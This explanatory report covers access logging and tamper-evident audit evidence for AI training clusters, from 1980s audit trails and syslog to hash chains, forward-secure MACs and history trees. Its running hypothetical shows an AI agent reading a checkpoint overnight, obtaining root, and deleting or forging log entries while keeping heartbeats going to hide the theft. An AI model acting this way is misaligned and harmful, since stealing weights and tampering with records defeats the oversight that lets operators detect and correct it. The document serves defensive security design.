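# Logging and audit evidence for access to AI training infrastructure

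## What an access log for AI training systems must show

An access log is a computer system's record of who or what reached it, when, and with what result. On the systems that train AI models, such logs cover the people, programs and AI agents that reach the machines, the stored data and the model weights. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and opening files. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief can also remove the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on how developers might reach the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND.

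Usually nobody reads these logs, or an engineer reads them to find out why a job failed. They matter more after a theft, an accident or an accusation, when investigators have to work out what happened from records that someone else may have had reason to change. OpenAI and two outside research groups faced that task in the summer of 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face.

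### The parts of a training cluster

Training a large model takes many computers working in sync. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes one such cluster in unusual detail. It had 63 hosts (servers, also called nodes), 60 for training and three spare. Each host had eight accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, for a total of 504. Three physically separate networks connected the hosts, one each for computation, storage and management. Lablup and four other companies shared the monitoring. This is a mid-sized system. The cluster in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) had 24,000 accelerators, and Meta used up to 16,000 of them to train its model.

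During training, the job regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure sets it back by hours rather than weeks. Checkpoints go to shared storage that every host can reach, and one saved late in training is worth about as much to a thief as the finished model.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data center into four zones. The accelerators and their hosts form the computing zone, and the data storage zone holds the checkpoints and training data. Users enter through the access zone, which contains the login gateway. The management zone holds the job scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that decides which hosts run each job.

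An earlier NIST guide, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), also places in the management zone the services that check identities and set the clocks, the repositories of code and system software, and the storage for system-wide logs. So the logs are normally kept alongside the systems they describe, often under the same administrators.

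Many developers use a cloud company's identity provider, the service that checks sign-ins and issues temporary credentials. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) named Microsoft's Entra ID as the company's provider. It also described an internal service for requesting access to the storage that holds model weights. More than one person had to approve each request, and the permission expired after a set period unless someone renewed it.

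### Who uses it

In security engineering, a principal is any person, program or agent that a system identifies and grants access to. In AI training, principals include researchers, who submit jobs and read the results, and administrators, who configure the machines and can use root, the account with unlimited rights on each machine. Outside evaluators sometimes get temporary access to test a model before release.

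Much of the traffic comes from service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. In the pipeline that *GneissWeb* (2025) describes, software submits an approved training job as soon as the hardware is free, evaluates each checkpoint as the job saves it, and sends the scores to a database. On Lablup's cluster, software restarted failed jobs without waiting for a person. It made 73 attempts in 73 days, with a median gap of 11 minutes.

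AI agents are the newest principals and the hardest to classify. They run as programs but choose their own next step, as an employee does, so Guo and Tomlinson count them among the insiders. Thiergart recommends that developers treat them as a new type of insider threat. Saul, who leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers after a security incident, reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025) that the service accounts and keys AI systems create never appear in the inventories responders use.

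### Log, audit trail, audit evidence

NIST's glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail* must also be sufficient for someone to reconstruct the sequence of events from beginning to end. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, treats the two terms as synonyms but wants the trail to be "independently verifiable".

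Audit evidence must meet an even stricter standard. It consists of records and proof of where they came from and that nobody has changed them, strong enough for an auditor, a regulator or a court to rely on. A line in a text file doesn't meet that standard, because anyone who can edit the file could have added it.

The required contents of a single log record were settled long ago. *An Introduction to Computer Security*, an old NIST handbook, calls for the time, the user, the program or command, and the result. It also recommends recording the command's parameters. A record showing that a user tried to delete a log file is much more useful than one showing only that the user deleted something.

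### A checkpoint read at 02:14

In a hypothetical case, a researcher signs in at 18:40, passes through the login gateway and submits a job. The job starts an AI agent on one of the hosts, with instructions to test the newest checkpoints of a model in training. The researcher goes home. At 02:14 the agent opens a checkpoint in storage and reads all of it.

Healthy clusters produce large reads at odd hours, so the read is not suspicious in itself. Lablup analysed 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, more than nine a day, and measured 20 occasions on which a restarting job loaded a checkpoint back from storage. To show that this read was the start of a theft, an investigator would have to tie it to a job and the job to a person, then find out where the data went.

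Seven layers of the cluster could each record part of this information. The table shows a typical arrangement, but products differ, and several of these records exist only if an administrator has turned them on. The harness in the last row is the software that runs a model's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the model issues.

| Layer | Main fields | Who or what writes the record | Who could alter it |
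|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Researcher's account, sign-in method, source address, result, time, expiry of the credential | The sign-in service, often at a cloud company | Identity administrators; the cloud company |
| Login gateway | Account, source address, destination host, start and end of the session | Gateway software | Gateway administrators; an intruder with root on the gateway |
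| Scheduler | Job number, submitting account, program, hosts, start and end, exit status | Scheduler service in the management zone | Cluster administrators |
| Host kernel (the core of the operating system) | Process number, user number, program, file path, operation, result, time | The host on which the agent runs | Anyone with root on that host, including an agent that obtains it |
| Storage service | File name, operation, address of the requesting host, account or user number, bytes returned, time | Storage servers | Storage administrators |
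| Network | Source and destination addresses, bytes, start and end; no file name and no person | Switches or separate collectors | Network administrators |
| Agent's harness | Model, instructions, each tool call with its arguments and output, time | The harness, usually on the agent's own host | The researcher; the host's administrators; the agent, if it can write to the file |

An investigator can't answer the whole question from any single row, and would probably start with the storage record, which gives the file, the time and a host's address. The scheduler's record shows which job held that host at 02:14 and which account submitted it. The identity provider's record connects that account to a sign-in at 18:40, and the gateway's record shows where the sign-in came from. Only the harness log has the agent's instructions and the exact command, but the agent could have rewritten that log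 more easily than any other record. The network record may be the only evidence of what happened after the read. If it shows that a similar volume of data left the host for an outside address at 02:20, that is a reason to worry.

The official advice on where to log fits this case badly. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft that adapts federal security controls to large clusters, gives the management zone the highest priority for detailed logging and the access zone the next. Storage and computing come last, because many hosts working in parallel generate huge and often duplicate logs that can slow the system down. The cost is real. But the read at 02:14 took place entirely in the two zones at the bottom of the list. (Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final overlay in May 2026.)

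### Five things that evidence needs

The first requirement is attribution, which means that each record can be traced to one principal. A sample log in the handbook shows how easily this fails. On 27 January somebody logs in as root at the console and reboots the machine, and the log records only "root". The next day user1 switches to root and reboots, and the log records user1. The same problem arises if the agent at 02:14 used the researcher's own credentials, because the storage record would look exactly as it would if the researcher had read the file by hand. Giving the agent a separate account only partly solves this. On cluster file systems, as the 2024 NIST guide explains, the host's operating system usually enforces the access rules, so the user number in the storage record may be only what the host reported.

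Completeness is harder to check, because there is nothing to inspect when a record is missing. Accelerators and fast networks often move data directly between the memories of two machines. Guo and colleagues warn that these transfers may bypass the kernel and lose its protections. The kernel's log would presumably miss them too. Finding no record of a second read is therefore evidence that none happened only if the log comes from a layer that would have recorded it.

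Integrity means that nobody has edited or removed a record since the system wrote it, or inserted one the system didn't write. Clusters are weak here because their hosts trust one another. According to Guo and colleagues, root on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the cluster, depending on the configuration. Where that holds, the distinctions in the right-hand column of the table disappear, and an attacker who compromises one host can tamper with most of the records the table lists.

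An access log must also have trustworthy timestamps. In the handbook's sample log, user1 obtains root on 12 February at 08:53:22. The next entry, dated 17 February at 08:57:50, records that user1 set the date. The machine may have been quiet for five days, or user1 may have moved the date forward about four and a half minutes after obtaining root. It is impossible to tell which from the log alone. Much smaller errors do harm on a training cluster. If automatic restarts are about 11 minutes apart, a storage clock that is 15 minutes slow could cause the 02:14 read to be attributed to the wrong job.

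Finally, the records must be kept until someone needs them. Saul warns that telemetry not collected before an incident will not be available afterwards, and he advises keeping logs for at least as long as an organisation typically takes to notice a problem. Logs can also be lost within minutes if the central logging service fails. Many clusters use diskless hosts, which, according to the draft overlay, have no local storage to hold logs during such a failure.

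### Who might want a record changed

An outside intruder wants to hide the break-in and keep the access. Intruders usually begin with one stolen account or one vulnerable machine, so a copy of the log on a different machine preserves evidence of the break-in until they reach that machine too. How long that takes depends mostly on how many machines root access covers.

An insider with administrator rights doesn't need to break in, and may well run the machine that holds the copy of the log. The remedy is to have someone else control the log. The handbook notes that staff who administer access controls may have no need for access to the audit logs. Granting fewer permanent rights also helps. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was reducing standing privileges in its research environment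 and improving its collection of security logs.

Separating duties inside a company does not protect the records from the company itself. The operator of a cluster employs all the administrators in the table, decides what to record and for how long, and may face a lawsuit or a regulator over what the records contain. It can conceal activity without forging anything by leaving a log switched off, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so to hide something or to save storage. Operators also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. OpenAI's 2024 post says that the company deliberately withholds the details of its detection systems, which makes sense against intruders but leaves outsiders unable to judge what those systems would have caught. The only protection against the operator is something that was already outside its control when the event took place, such as a copy of the records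 held by someone else.

Unlike the other three, the AI agent may damage the log without meaning to. An agent told to free disk space might delete the directory where its own harness records its actions. An agent that does want to hide something has the same opportunity, along with valid credentials and a whole night without supervision. An independent record, made by a separate system and stored where the agent cannot write, protects against both. In the example, the storage service's record would qualify unless the agent had also obtained a storage administrator's key. Keeping agents from writing to such records may get harder. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expects models to do most security work soon, and an agent that does security work could well have administrator rights over the logs.

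### What the records are for

How much of this matters depends on how the log is used. Detection has to be fast: OpenAI said in August 2026 that its monitoring of agents is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. A detection system can also discard many records. The handbook describes tools that remove routine ones, such as those of nightly backups, and may halve the volume. Routine checkpoint reads are an obvious candidate for the same filtering.

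An investigator may need those discarded records months later. Investigation can be slow, but it requires old, detailed entries from several layers with synchronized clocks.

Proof of compliance shows that the organisation kept and reviewed its logs as some rule required. A company could pass a compliance audit without anyone examining the read at 02:14. Guo and Tomlinson find the traditional audit method, a snapshot of the system on one date, too coarse for AI data centres. They call for automated logging at every point where data moves, but concede that doing this without slowing training is a significant engineering problem.

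An access log has to meet the highest standard when it is used as proof to outsiders. A regulator, a court or another company whose systems an agent entered must be able to rely on the log without relying on whoever kept it. If a developer produces a storage log showing that the agent read one checkpoint and nothing else, outsiders can't tell from the log alone whether someone removed the record of a second read.

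## From local audit trails to remote log servers, 1980–2009

Computer operators used audit trails for billing before anyone used them for security. Time on a shared machine was expensive, so the operating system recorded who ran each job and how long it took. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a report by the consultancy James P. Anderson Co. for a customer, was an early attempt to find misuse in these records.

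The customer already collected the records daily and kept several years' worth on tape. But most of the resulting reports went to the data-processing staff, who were among the people best able to bypass the logs. Some of them could open data files directly with programming tools, which left no trace in the logs of the applications that normally handled the data.

James P. Anderson Co. ranked inside threats by how hard they are to detect from audit records. A masquerader, who uses someone else's account, adds activity to the owner's, and this may stand out by its hour, frequency, data volume or choice of files. A legitimate user who abuses their own access is harder to detect, because there may be no extra activity. Detecting either one depends on a stable idea of normal use, and the company conceded that unusual hours don't help identify misuse by someone who might work at any time of day.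 An AI agent that tests checkpoints overnight is such a user, so the hour of the 02:14 read would not help an analyst.

The clandestine user is the hardest to detect, having taken control of the operating system and being able to switch off the recording of their own actions. The consultants thought it virtually impossible to find this user from the machine's own records, since the analyst has to look for something that isn't there. They suggested continuously comparing the operating system's code with a reference copy, and measuring processor use from outside the machine to find unlogged work, though they gave the second method very little chance of success.

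A better proposal was to give each major component its own audit trail, written by a small computer attached to that component. The idea came from experience with networks, where an intruder who crosses several machines leaves records on each and would have to subvert all of them to stay hidden. This protection fails if control of one machine gives control of the next, as root access to one host does on some training clusters.

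### What the Orange Book required

In 1983 the US government published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, which graded commercial computers from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection). The Department of Defense (1985) reissued it with revisions as a mandatory standard for its own evaluations. The criteria required auditing for systems rated C2, the second-lowest class above D, or higher.

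A C2 system had to be able to record sign-ins, file openings and deletions, program starts, and actions by operators and administrators. The 1985 revision added "other security relevant events" to the list, according to *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the changes. Each record needed the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Sign-in records also needed the origin, such as a terminal number, and file records needed the file's name. Under these rules, the read at 02:14 would have left a usable record.

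The Orange Book assigned recording to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce a system's security rules. A program has to request a file through the trusted computing base, which checks the user's rights and opens the file or refuses. The trusted computing base can therefore record the request in storage that ordinary programs cannot write to. If each program kept its own record, a malicious program could leave things out. The Department of Defense wanted audit data protected so that investigators could trace a violation to the responsible party. It also held that no system is truly secure if someone can tamper with the mechanisms that enforce its rules.

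Only authorised people could read the trail. One reason, given in the 1980 report, is that users make mistakes when they sign in, so a log of failed attempts may contain their passwords.

These measures protected the trail against ordinary users, but much less against administrators, who could choose whose actions to audit, or against an intruder who broke the trusted part itself. The 1985 revision seems to acknowledge the second problem, since it replaced "tamperproof" with "tamper resistant" in a passage on what manufacturers had to document.

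*A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a companion to the Orange Book, went beyond the Orange Book's criteria by recommending that auditors select events by file as well as by user. An auditor could then see every access to a nuclear reactor file, whoever made it. Selecting by file is the better choice for model weights, because an audit of selected users would miss a checkpoint read by an account nobody had thought to watch.

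### The printers at Berkeley

In August 1986, an accounting problem was the first sign of an intruder at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) recounts that the laboratory's accounting program couldn't balance its books because someone had added an account without a billing address.

The intruder used a bug in a text editor to become system manager, the equivalent of root. He disabled accounting and audit trails wherever possible. This made him a clandestine user in the 1980 report's sense, and the laboratory could no longer rely on its own computer's records of him.

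Stoll's team put printers and recorders on every line into the machine. These were serial lines, which can feed several receivers at once, so one copy of each keystroke went to the computer and another to a printer or to the floppy disk of a nearby computer. The intruder had complete control of the machine but could not detect the second receiver or alter what it had already printed. Stoll considered monitoring software inside the operating system a worse choice because it would have slowed the machine, needed privileges that might open new security holes, and warned the intruder. The staff discussed the case by telephone because the intruder also searched the laboratory's email for signs that someone had noticed him.

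Over ten months, Berkeley staff watched the intruder attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30. The printouts covered virtually every session, and other records that he could not reach filled in the rest. He had dialled out through the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia, whose telephone bills showed that the attacks had started months before Berkeley noticed them.

The printouts were an independent record that the intruder could neither see nor alter. They showed what he typed, but finding out who he was took nearly a year of tracing. Matching the records was also difficult, because the computers' clocks had drifted by several minutes and the clock used for the local network's connection records had drifted by several hours. Even a good record is useless if nobody looks at it, and of all the sites he tried to enter, only five contacted Stoll's team about an attempted break-in.

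A printer on the line would capture much less today because remote sessions are normally encrypted. The recorder has to be at one end of the connection, usually on a machine that somebody administers.

### How syslog works

Printers were practical for one laboratory but not for a network with hundreds of machines. Most Unix systems instead adopted syslog, a program and network protocol that Eric Allman wrote for the Berkeley version of Unix. The protocol had been in use for years before *The BSD syslog Protocol* (Lonvick, 2001) described how existing software behaved. It was published as RFC 3164 in the document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards.

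If the storage server in the running example used syslog, its record of the read might look like this:

`<110>Mar 12 02:14:09 store3 filelog: read ok uid=5012 from=10.0.4.17 file=/ckpt/91000`

The number in angle brackets combines two codes:

priority = 8 × facility + severity

The facility is the part of the system that produced the message. Kernel messages have code 0, security and authorisation messages 4, and log audit messages 13. Severity runs from 0, for an unusable system, to 7, for debugging details. Dividing 110 by 8 gives 13 with a remainder of 6, so this is an audit message of severity 6, "informational". The local time, machine name and program name follow, and the rest is free text. The time has no year or time zone, which makes old archives awkward to use.

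A program sends its message to the syslog process on its own machine. That process looks up the message's facility and severity in a list of rules that determine whether it writes the message to a file, shows it on a screen, forwards it over the network, or does several of these. Lonvick calls the receiving machine a collector if it stores the message and a relay if it passes the message on. Collectors were later called remote log servers.

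The forwarding rules matter a great deal for evidence. Lonvick gives the example of an administrator who keeps all messages locally and forwards only those of high severity. This is sensible for running a network, where serious faults need attention first, but a successful read of a checkpoint is not a fault. The message above has severity 6, so under such a rule its only copy would stay on the storage server.

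### What the early protocol left out

Syslog sent its messages over UDP, an internet protocol that does not confirm delivery. Messages could disappear when the network was congested, or an attacker in the right position could intercept and discard them, without the sender or receiver knowing.

The protocol also did not authenticate the sender. Receivers had to treat any packet that arrived at port 514 as a syslog message, and they did not have to check that the machine name inside matched the packet's source address. Lonvick describes an attacker who stops a critical process, which produces a notice, and then forges a second notice that the process has restarted. In another example, the attacker records a machine's normal messages, takes the machine off the network, and replays the messages with new timestamps so that administrators see nothing unusual.

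Messages also lacked integrity protection. Standard network checks might catch accidental damage, but nothing stopped someone between sender and collector from rewriting a message. An attacker could also fill the collector's disk with false messages. Overwriting the oldest records keeps the disk from filling, but it also lets an attacker erase evidence by sending enough false messages.

Several later standards dealt with these gaps. *Reliable Delivery for syslog* (New and Rose, 2001) carried messages over TCP, which confirms receipt and resends lost data, and added encryption and authentication. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009), published as RFC 5424, replaced Lonvick's description. It separated the format of a message from the method of sending it, so the same message could travel over any transport. It also added a year and a time zone to timestamps and let messages carry named fields,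 including a sequence number. The format alone could not guarantee delivery, and RFC 5424 still lists replay and reliable delivery among its security considerations.

RFC 5425, also from 2009, specifies how to send syslog messages over TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. The two machines can verify each other with certificates, and nobody on the network between them can read a message, or change one without being detected. But the protection ends at each receiver. A relay decrypts every message before passing it on and could change it. Once the collector has written a message to disk, nothing in the file proves what arrived over the network.

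*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes a method in which the sender of log messages periodically adds a message called a signature block. The block contains hashes of earlier messages, which are short fingerprints that change if the text changes, and the sender signs it with a secret key. A reader can then confirm the origin, order and integrity of the messages and notice if any are missing, even years later on a copy that has passed through several relays. The check fails if an intruder on the sending machine gets the key and signs false messages with it. Cryptographers were already working on part of that problem with hash chains, which tie each record to the one before.

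### What a remote server protects

If the agent obtains root on its host at 02:20, six minutes after the read, it can delete any logs that exist only on that host. It cannot delete or alter entries that a remote log server has already received.

Remote logging does not protect records still waiting on the host. If the host sends its logs in batches every ten minutes and the last batch left at 02:12, an agent that controls the host can delete the record of a later read before anyone else has a copy. Forwarding each record immediately normally cuts the delay to less than a second, but records still pile up on the host whenever the network or the log server is down. TCP confirms only that the receiving machine's networking software has the data, so a crash before the server writes it to disk can still lose it.

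Sequence numbers reveal some of these losses. If the server has the host's records 4,810 and 4,812, then 4,811 is missing. But numbering does not reveal that the last records are missing, because no later record arrives to expose the gap. A host that stops sending records may be idle, broken or controlled by an intruder.

Administrators therefore configure hosts to send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that includes the number of the latest record. Suppose the 02:19 heartbeat gives 4,812 as the latest record, the server has every record up to that number, and the 02:20 heartbeat never arrives. An investigator then knows that the server received every numbered record up to 02:19 and that the silence began within the next minute. If the server raises an alarm when a heartbeat is late, someone may investigate while the agent is still running.

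A more careful agent with root could keep the heartbeats and the numbering going while preventing its own actions from being recorded. It could also add false records, such as one describing a large transfer at 02:20 as a scheduled backup. Because these records do come from that host, they would arrive over a properly authenticated connection, possibly with a valid signature. Authentication doesn't verify that a record is true. The defence, proposed in 1980, is to keep separate trails for separate components. If the storage server's trail includes a read that the host's log lacks, the host's log is incomplete.

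### Keeping administrators out of the log

The storage server's record helps only if the agent, or whoever directs it, can't change the copy on the log server. If the same administrators run both the cluster and the log server with the same credentials, anyone who steals one password can use the cluster and erase the evidence. Separate administration requires different people and accounts, and preferably a different identity provider, because whoever controls a shared one can give themselves access to both systems.

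Write-once storage limits what even the log server's own administrators can do, because it accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Stoll's paper printouts worked in much the same way, but without a set date. The storage preserves false records as well as true ones, and an administrator who can move its clock forward may be able to end the protection early. It also makes flooding more dangerous, because the system cannot delete junk to make room. An attacker who fills the storage may stop new records from being stored at all, unless the server limits how much each machine can send.

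A stricter option is a one-way network link, often called a data diode. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter on the cluster's side and only a receiver on the log server's side. Records can leave the cluster, but nobody can use the link to sign in to the log server from the cluster, even with a stolen password. The drawback is that the server cannot send back confirmation that records arrived. TCP and TLS need traffic in both directions, so those connections have to end at a gateway in front of the link. The gateway then sends records across unconfirmed, much as the original syslog did. It can send each record several times, and sequence numbers let the server detect any that are still missing, but the server cannot request another copy.

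Kent and Souppaya summarised the practice of the period in their *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*, which NIST published in 2006 as Special Publication 800-92 and now plans to revise. They divided a logging system into the machines that produce records, the servers that store and analyse them, and the consoles where staff review them. They recommended that users and programs that must write to a log be able to add entries but not rename or delete the file. They also advised against recording passwords in logs, a danger the consultants had noticed in 1980.

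Kent and Souppaya thought the main difficulty was that organisations have limited staff to manage a continuously growing volume of logs. They also asked organisations to decide in advance what a machine should do when its logging fails, and accepted that the most important systems might need to stop working. Applying that rule to every host in a training cluster would be very expensive, because one failed log server could halt a job on thousands of accelerators. The rule is easier to justify for the storage service alone, which could refuse to release a checkpoint whenever it cannot record who is reading it.

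## Cryptographic logs that reveal alteration, 1997–2013

Remote servers and write-once storage make a log hard to alter. In the late 1990s, cryptographers began to assume that an attacker would eventually control the machine that held the log. They used hashes, message authentication codes and digital signatures to make any alteration detectable.

The fingerprints in signed syslog messages come from a hash function, which turns input of any length into a fixed-length number called a hash. In the common function SHA-256, the hash is 256 bits long. The same input always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given hash, or to find two inputs that produce the same hash. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can do it.

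A message authentication code, or MAC, is computed from a message and a secret key. Someone who has the key can recompute the code to confirm that the message came from another key holder and hasn't been changed since. But because the same key creates and checks the codes, anyone who can verify a MAC can also forge one.

To make digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key for signing and publishes another for checking, so anyone can verify a signature but only the signer can produce one. Signatures take far more computing than hashes or MACs, which matters when a log grows by thousands of records a second.

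### Why a hash chain needs a copy elsewhere

The simplest tamper-evident log stores a hash with each record, computed from that record and the hash before it:

Y(i) = H(Y(i−1), record i)

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. If someone edits record 940, its stored hash no longer matches the record. Correcting that hash makes the next record's hash wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

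An agent with root can change record 940 and recompute every later hash in the chain, which takes a fraction of a second for a few thousand records. The calculation needs no secret, so the new chain is as valid as the old one, and nobody can tell from the log alone that it is a forgery.

Now suppose the host had sent its latest hash, Y(1000), to another machine before the agent obtained root. The forged chain would end in a different hash, and the agent would have to break the hash function to find altered records that produce the original one. The 32-byte copy therefore reveals a change to any of the thousand records, though it can't restore the original text.

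A copy of the log's latest hash can go to a log server, an auditor or a newspaper. Schneier and Kelsey proposed in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that machines also exchange hashes with one another. Each machine writes the other's latest hash into its own log, so an attacker who rewrites one log has to rewrite its neighbours' logs as well. This adds very little protection on a cluster where root on one host amounts to root on all of them, so there the hash has to go to a machine with different administrators.

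Records written since the last copy left the host remain exposed, just as they do when a host forwards its logs in batches.

### Keys that the machine forgets

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining forward integrity, in a 1997 technical report. A log has this property if an attacker who takes over the machine cannot alter earlier entries without detection, even with every secret the machine still holds. In a longer paper, Bellare and Yee (2001) applied the idea to access logs on machines that intruders break into.

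The trick is to change the key constantly and destroy the old one. In Schneier and Kelsey's version, the host and a trusted machine first agree on a random key, K(1). For each new record, the host then does the following:

1. It adds the record to the hash chain, which gives Y(i).
2. It computes a MAC of Y(i) under the current key, K(i), and stores both values with the record.
3. It computes the next key, K(i+1) = H(K(i)).
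4. It overwrites K(i), leaving no copy.

The trusted machine has kept K(1), so it can hash forward to any later key and check every MAC. Neither the host nor anyone who takes it over can compute earlier keys from the current one.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypted each record under a separate key, which the host derives from K(i) and the record's type. The trusted machine can give an auditor the keys for storage reads, for example, and withhold those for sign-ins. The auditor can't work back from an encryption key to K(i), so an auditor who can read a record still can't forge it.

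An attacker might also delete the whole log and claim that it never existed. To prevent this, the host registers the log with the trusted machine at the start and records the reply. The two machines don't need a permanent connection. Schneier and Kelsey suggested sending diskettes by courier or reading a code of about 22 digits over the telephone. When the log ends, the host writes a closing record and erases its last key.

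Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, the journal version of the paper, say the method takes little computation, since each record needs only a few hashes, a MAC and some encryption. They saw it as a compromise, arguing that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to the trusted machine should just send it each record immediately. Their method protects records while they wait to be sent, and the system's designer can decide how long they may wait.

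### A takeover at entry 1,000

The agent in the running example obtains root at 02:20. Suppose its host last sent a batch of records at 02:12, ending with entry 930. Entry 940 records the checkpoint read at 02:14, and entry 1,000 records the command that gave the agent root. By the time the agent has control, the host has computed K(1001) and erased K(1000).

| What the agent tries | Keys it needs | What a full check finds |
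|---|---|---|
| Change entry 940 | K(940) to K(1000), all erased | The MACs fail from entry 940 onwards |
| Delete entries 940–1,000 and resume at 1,001 | K(1001), which it has | 61 entries are missing |
| Write false entries from 1,001 onwards | K(1001), which it has | Nothing wrong |
| Delete entries 940–1,000 and stop the log | None | A log that ends at entry 939, as after a crash |

The agent would have to reverse the hash function to recover K(1000) from K(1001). If it took over just before the host changed keys, it would also get K(1000) and could rewrite entry 1,000. Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the host could erase a key permanently, but a snapshot of the host's memory taken at 02:00 would contain the key from that time. The agent could use that key to rewrite everything logged since.

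Schneier and Kelsey considered false new entries the main limitation of their work. An attacker can leave the old entries alone and continue the log as if nothing had happened. The attacker might even stage a fake attack hours after the real one so that investigators misdate the break-in. Investigators can rely on entries made before the takeover only if they know when it happened, and they can't learn that from the log if the break-in left no record.

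The outcome in the first row depends on checking every MAC, which Schneier and Kelsey's procedure didn't always do. An auditor could check a log still on the host by recomputing the hash chain and sending only the last hash and its MAC to the trusted machine. They reasoned that a correct MAC on the last hash authenticates everything before it.

Ma and Tsudik showed in 2008 that an auditor who checks only the chain and the last MAC can accept a forged log. Suppose the agent changes entry 940 and recomputes the chain up to entry 1,000. It leaves the 61 old MACs unchanged, although they no longer match the entries, and writes entry 1,001 with a valid MAC under K(1001). The chain and the last MAC are both valid, so the auditor accepts the log. The trusted machine detects the forgery only when it receives the full log and checks each MAC, which may be much later.

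### Cutting off the end

The last row of the table is the most difficult case because an intruder wants to remove the entries from just before the takeover, which are at the end of the log. Ma and Tsudik call deleting them a truncation attack. Schneier and Kelsey had expected the trusted machine to detect the deletion at its next contact with the host, but it can do so only if it has the correct entry count.

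A closing record helps a little in detecting truncation, since a log without one didn't end properly. But a crash can also leave a log without a closing record, and hosts in large clusters crash often enough that a missing one doesn't prove tampering. Bellare and Yee's design adds a record at the end of each period containing that period's entry count. This exposes deletions within a finished period, but an attacker can still remove the last few periods entirely, including their counts.

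The heartbeats described earlier solve most of the problem, because they give another machine a record of how far the log had got. Ma and Tsudik objected that this kind of synchronization requires logging at a fixed rate, while real events come unevenly. They were considering devices such as medical implants, which rarely connect to anything. For a host on a permanent network, one short message a minute seems a small burden.

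Their own answer works without a connection. The host combines all the MACs into a single value, or tag:

μ(i) = H(μ(i−1), MAC of record i under K(i))

It then erases the previous tag, the separate MAC and the old key. To make the log end convincingly at entry 939, the agent needs μ(939), but the host has only μ(1000). The agent can't extract the earlier tag from the later one, and recomputing it would require K(1). It has to hand over either all 1,000 entries or a log that fails the check. It can also destroy the tag, which would prove that somebody tampered with the log but wouldn't show what they removed.

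Aggregation also saves space. Schneier and Kelsey's method needs at least 512 bits of hash and MAC for every record, while Ma and Tsudik store two tags for the entire log, one for the auditor and one for the trusted machine. The auditor has the key to its own tag and could forge it, but could not forge the trusted machine's.

However, one damaged record invalidates the whole tag without showing which record it was, and checking a single record means processing all of them. Keeping the individual MACs in the log would fix this, but an attacker could then combine the first 939 into a valid tag, so Ma and Tsudik had to extend the scheme to let the log keep individual MACs safely.

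In all the MAC-based schemes, whoever runs the trusted machine knows K(1) and can forge the log from its first entry. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public keys to separate writing a log from verifying it, and Ma and Tsudik also built aggregate versions with signatures. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the fastest of these took 5.55 milliseconds per entry, or about 180 entries a second, and needed 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries. That may be fast enough to log checkpoint reads, but probably not every file operation on a busy host.

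Even if a log uses public-key signatures, a company that keeps a copy of its first private key can later write a completely different history and sign every entry correctly.

### The history tree

In 2009, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, described a design that no longer required trust in the server keeping the log, even at the start. After each new record, the server must sign and release a hash, now usually called a tree head, that covers every record so far. Auditors collect these tree heads and ask the server to prove that they all describe the same history.

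A hash chain could do this, but only slowly. To show that a record lies behind a given hash, the server has to send everything in between. In a log of 80 million records, Crosby and Wallach estimated, proving that one randomly chosen record is present might take 800 MB of data. They replaced the chain with a tree. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                       H1-8
            H1-4                  H5-8
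       H1-2      H3-4        H5-6      H7-8
      h1  h2    h3  h4      h5  h6    h7  h8
```

The bottom row contains the hash of each entry. Each value above is the hash of the two below it, so H1-2 = H(h1, h2) and H1-4 = H(H1-2, H3-4). The value at the top, H1-8, is the tree head. The server adds a 0 in front of an entry and a 1 in front of a pair before hashing, which stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

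An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the server sends the entry and three hashes, h4, H1-2 and H5-8. The auditor makes four calculations:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get H3-4.
3. Hash H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4.
4. Hash H1-4 with H5-8 and compare the result with the signed tree head.

A false entry 3 would give a different h3, and the server would have to break the hash function to produce the same head. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

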